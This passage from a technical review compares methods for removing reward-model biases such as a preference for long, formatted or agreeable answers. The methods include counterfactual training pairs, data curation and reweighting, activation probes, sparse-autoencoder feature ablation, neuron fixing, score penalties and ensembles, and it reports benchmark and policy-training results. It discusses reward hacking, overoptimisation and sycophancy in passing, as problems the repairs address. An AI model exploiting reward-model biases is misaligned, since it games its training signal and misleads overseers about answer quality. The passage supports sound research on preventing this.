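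On RM-Bench, a reward model's preference for elaborate answers raises its accuracy on Easy pairs and lowers it on Hard pairs. Removing that preference should lower Easy accuracy and raise Hard accuracy until both match accuracy on Normal pairs, so some loss of Easy accuracy is a sign of success. The correction has done harm if Normal accuracy falls, or if Easy accuracy drops below Normal accuracy.

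### Adding or relabelling training pairs

Counterfactual pairs can be used to reduce a bias as well as measure it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork preference data in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They left the preferred response unchanged, so only the rejected response in each new pair has the feature. They then mixed the new pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained their reward models further on the combined data.

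Averaged over five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for answers that agree with the user. The models had originally chosen lists about as often as people did, and agreeable answers slightly less often, so training on pairs in which these features always lose made the models undervalue them. Before using this method, a developer needs to check that the reward model favours the feature more than people do.

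Curating preference data improves the labels without targeting any one feature. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and trained eight reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. They first curated about a million pairs over eight rounds. People verified some labels, using a search engine to check factual claims and having code run to see whether it worked. Language models labelled other pairs, using similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. In each round, the researchers found pairs that the current reward model got wrong and selected similar ones for labelling. They then used reward models and language models to check the remaining millions automatically.

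The table compares three of the new models with an older, larger one from the same company on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model (Gemma 2, 27B) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

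Hard accuracy rose without a fall in Easy accuracy because the new models are also much better at judging content. Good labels are evidently not enough for a small network. All three models were trained on the same data, but the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is 35.5 points for the smallest and 10.5 points for the Llama model.

In an earlier version of the project, training on 12 million extra uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than one trained on the small starting set. Human curation raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidance and tools for checking claims. Annotators who can't check an answer may well judge it by its appearance, which would explain part of this difference, although the experiment did not measure style separately.

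Models from this series also penalise wordy mathematics and reward triple spaces in political answers. A reward model learns little from careful labels about a feature that rarely differs between the two responses in a pair, and these labels may have overcorrected the preference for length.

### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

*Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, keeps the original pairs and changes how much each one counts in training. The method estimates how every training pair affects a benchmark, then works backwards from the desired result:

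1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 Skywork pairs.
2. Nudge its weights at random, staying close to the trained model and keeping the training loss low. This produces many slightly different versions.
3. Record each version's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If the versions that do better on a training pair also do better on Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.
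4. Set a target. The main one asked for a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on Hard pairs, with a smaller reduction on Normal pairs.
5. Calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should meet the target, and train a new reward model with those weights.

Every pair starts with a weight of 1. For the 5.3% of pairs where the calculation gave a negative weight, the researchers swapped the labels, so the new model learned to prefer the response that the annotator had rejected. Strictly, the calculation holds only for small changes in weight, and these were large, but experiments showed that it still changed the weights in a useful direction.

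The results below are averages over five training runs.

| RM-Bench subject | Easy, before → after | Normal, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
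| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Overall, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. In chat, Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points and the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared. But Easy and Hard accuracy in chat are both still more than 8 points below Normal accuracy, so the new model probably still reacts to style, favouring elaborate answers on some chat prompts and plain ones on others.

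In code, Hard accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, and the model still preferred elaborate answers. Poor knowledge of code does not explain this result, because a model that ignored style and guessed would get 50% of Hard pairs right, far more than 29.4%. The preference also remained under a second target, which set separate goals for each subject and pushed hardest on code but added just 2.1 points.

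The worst side effect was a 44.1-point fall in Easy accuracy on safety prompts that sound dangerous but should be answered. The wrong response to these prompts is a refusal, which is usually much shorter than the correct full answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the annotator had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the loss shrank to 13.3 points and the overall gain on Hard pairs remained. An advantage of working on the data is that researchers can trace a fault to particular examples and correct it.

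The target with separate goals for each subject avoided the problem without a reset. Accuracy on Easy pairs from those safety prompts fell by 1.7 points, while accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 10.2 points overall. But this target swapped the labels of 18.1% of pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the simpler target.

The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. They derived the weights from the model's losses on the same pairs they later used to measure accuracy, so the gain on Hard pairs may overstate how much less the model relies on style elsewhere. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but the researchers also consulted it when they chose the target, and its pairs do not isolate style.

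Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, and each target needs a new training run. Developers can reuse the weights within a model family. Those computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion version and 13.6 on the 27-billion version. The gain was 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Removing a direction from the model's activations

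A reward model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, from which its last layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues look for the direction in which a biased feature moves h. For length, they average h over wordy correct solutions and over concise correct solutions to the same questions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. They call this direction p a probe, and replace h with

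h − α(p·h)p.

Here p·h is the component of h along the probe, and α is the share of that component to remove. If h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0) and α is 1, the new state is (0, 4). When the last layer computes the score as w·h + b, replacing w with w − α(w·p)p and leaving h unchanged gives the same score. A developer can therefore make the repair once, in the last layer, and score responses with no extra computation.

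The method reduced the biases related to length, hedging and option order. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model. The newer models instead penalised wordy answers in mathematics, and the probe reduced this bias too. But for Skywork's Llama-based model, the correlation on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Fein and colleagues regard this rise as the expected correction. It could also be a small side effect, since a model that penalises wordy mathematics may already favour longer answers on other prompts.

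How much of the component to remove depends on the model. One test checks whether a statement of high confidence earns the top score mainly when the reward model can identify the right answer. Removing the whole component (α = 1) raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one, probably because that model's response to confident wording carried useful information. Removing half the component left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged.

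The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The activations that signal agreement overlap with those that signal a good answer. Fein and colleagues expect that correcting a single direction will also not remove the preference for particular language models' styles, since that preference is mixed with content and varies with the prompt.

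Applying the length, option-order and hedging corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' formal test accepted any loss below 5 points, but 5 points is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The measured loss of 0.8 points is therefore better evidence than the passed test that the corrections do little harm to accuracy.

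They also used the length correction in best-of-64 selection. For the AlpacaEval test, they built a new probe from similar prompts, because one made from mathematics may not suit open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the link between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the selected answers' length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

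### Switching off features and neurons

A hidden state mixes many signals, so a single direction may carry more than the bias. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the signals with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct each hidden state from a few features out of a large set. One of these features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown.

SteerRM compares 500 answers that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in Markdown with copies stripped of the markup. It ranks features of the reward model's hidden state by how much more active they are on the Markdown versions, favouring those whose difference is consistent, and picks the top ten. Whenever the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero and rebuilds the hidden state from the rest. Most Markdown features were in the second to fourth of the model's 32 layers, where networks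 tend to process the surface of a text.

Across six Llama-based reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The method needs no retraining, but it does require an existing sparse autoencoder for the underlying language model. The autoencoder also rebuilds the model's state inexactly. In the layers Sun and colleagues used, this moved reward scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, before they switched anything off. Such shifts could matter in reinforcement learning even where the ranking of responses stays the same.

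A cruder version, which subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from the hidden states, reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. The Skywork model then got 81.5% of Hard pairs right but only 20.8% of Easy ones, so it had acquired a strong bias against formatting. Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of repair requires sparse features, but the comparison does not establish that, because the cruder version subtracted the same vector from plain responses too. Fein and colleagues succeeded without an autoencoder by using a probe, which removes only as much of the direction as each response contains.

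Switching off features chosen for one model can overcorrect the bias in another. Switching off Tulu 3's own Markdown features lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 86.4% and raised its Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 44.2%. Switching off the Skywork model's features in Tulu 3 instead lowered Easy accuracy to 54.2%, raised Hard accuracy to 62.3%, and reduced Normal accuracy by more than 10 points.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) intervene on individual neurons in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They chose five features that a program can count: length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and words shared with the prompt. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature, then fixed those neurons at their median values during scoring. The method draws on causal analysis.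 Fixing the neurons that carry length, for example, gives them the same activity for every response, so length can no longer affect the score through them. The method's weakness is that it selects neurons by correlation, and a neuron that tracks length may also track thoroughness.

The method fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and fewer than 0.1% in the larger FsfairX. The effects on RM-Bench were small. GRM's Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points and its Easy accuracy fell by 0.5, while FsfairX's Hard accuracy fell by 0.8 instead of improving.

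### Choosing a correction for each dataset

The methods above apply one fixed correction, but a reward model can score longer answers higher on some prompts and lower on others. *BiasReducer*, by Liu and colleagues, prepares several corrections and chooses among them for each new dataset. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis.

For each attribute, the method trains a detector that reads the hidden state, and finds the direction C in which the state varies with the detector's output. It then edits the last layer:

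new w = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

If C has length 1, this is the same edit as probe removal with λ in place of α. The two methods differ in how they find the direction and set the strength. This method picks the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a limit. For a new dataset, it needs only responses and their scores. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines the highest-ranked edits.

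Averaged over five reward models, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On the Chatbot Arena pairs in which a person preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Further training with RRM, an existing method for making reward models more robust, gave gains of 4.2 and 4.8 points on the same tests. On a third test, JudgeBiasBench, an edit chosen for the dataset gave a gain of 6.0 points, compared with 1.0 for the single edit that had worked best on the original data.

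A reward model can score well on these tests by overcorrecting. One that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on the Arena pairs, and one that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on RM-Bench Hard. The main comparison omits Easy and Normal accuracy, which would show whether the edits went too far.

The policy results are better evidence. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies, each with both the original and the edited version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated their quality at 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10, respectively. For a small Llama policy, the edit shortened answers and left quality unchanged. Both policies also became less sycophantic than before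 training, which seems to conflict with what Fein and colleagues found. But the judge's ratings do not show whether the policies also agreed less with users who were right, the trade-off that made the probe fail.

### Adjusting the score

A length penalty subtracts points for length from the reward model's score without changing the model itself. Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with a penalty of one point per 1,000 characters. They also tested a regression that estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts the estimate. The table gives the results for FsfairX on RM-Bench.

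| Scoring method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons fixed at medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fixed penalty did best overall, and the regression replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a weaker preference for plain ones. Fein and colleagues point out that such corrections usually fit the relation between length and score across all prompts together, whereas best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. As a result, a long answer loses points even when the question needs one.

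Shinoda and colleagues also used the adjusted scores to label answers to 60,000 prompts and trained policies on them with DPO. In all four combinations of two reward models and two policies, the fixed penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval but a lower raw win rate than the unadjusted scores. They count this drop in the raw rate as a cost of the penalty, but some of it probably comes from AlpacaEval's judge, which favours long answers. The neuron method raised the length-controlled rate in all four cases and the raw rate in three.

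Fixing the neurons had little effect on length itself. With GRM as the reward model, training lengthened one policy's answers by 215 characters on average, and the intervention removed only about an eighth of that increase. The penalty made the answers shorter than they had been before training, but they contained more exclamation marks (0.66 per answer, compared with 0.50 without the penalty).

Ensembles instead address errors that one reward model makes and others do not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models score a response at about 2 and the fifth scores it at 0.2, the lowest-score rule gives it 0.2, so a policy gains little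 even if the other four overrate the response.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, using a larger reward model to supply the true score, and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n selection, neither rule led to overoptimisation even at n = 12,500, and the final true score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Taking the plain average still led to overoptimisation. With PPO, both rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

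The method does little about a bias that all five models learn from the same data. If each model adds b points for a closing phrase, the lowest score and the average both rise by b, and the disagreement between the models does not change. Shinoda and colleagues cite later work that supports this, a 2024 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and others whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

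### How the repairs compare

| Repair | What the developer must know or have | Main cost | Test with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | The feature, and how much people like it | Rewriting answers, further training | None |
| Large-scale curation | No particular feature | Human checking, labelling and training on millions of pairs | Best-of-n, RLHF |
| Reweighting | A benchmark that exposes the bias | About 2,000 processor-hours, then retraining | None |
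| Probe removal | The feature, with matched examples | Very little | Best-of-n |
| SteerRM | The feature, matched examples and a sparse autoencoder | Extra computation for every score | None |
| Fixing neurons | Features that a program can count | A search for the best settings | DPO |
| BiasReducer | A list of attributes, and responses from the new dataset | Training the detectors | Best-of-n, GRPO |
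| Length penalty | The direction and rough size of the bias | Almost none | DPO |
| Ensemble | No particular feature | Training and running several reward models | Best-of-n, PPO |

Most of the easy repairs require someone to name the bias first. Reweighting is more flexible because it can use a benchmark that exposes a fault nobody can describe precisely, but the benchmark's test pairs must still differ in the relevant feature. None of the targeted methods would have reduced the preference for triple spaces before the search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found it.

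The policy can explore in response to the repaired scores when it is trained with GRPO or PPO, but not in best-of-n selection or in the DPO experiments, where the reward models ranked five existing answers to each prompt. Among the repairs covered here that target a named bias, only BiasReducer was tested with GRPO or PPO, and with only one of its five reward models. That model had also gained the most from the edit on the Arena pairs (35.8 points, compared with 7.4 to 18.9 for the other four), so the policies trained with it probably show the method at its best.
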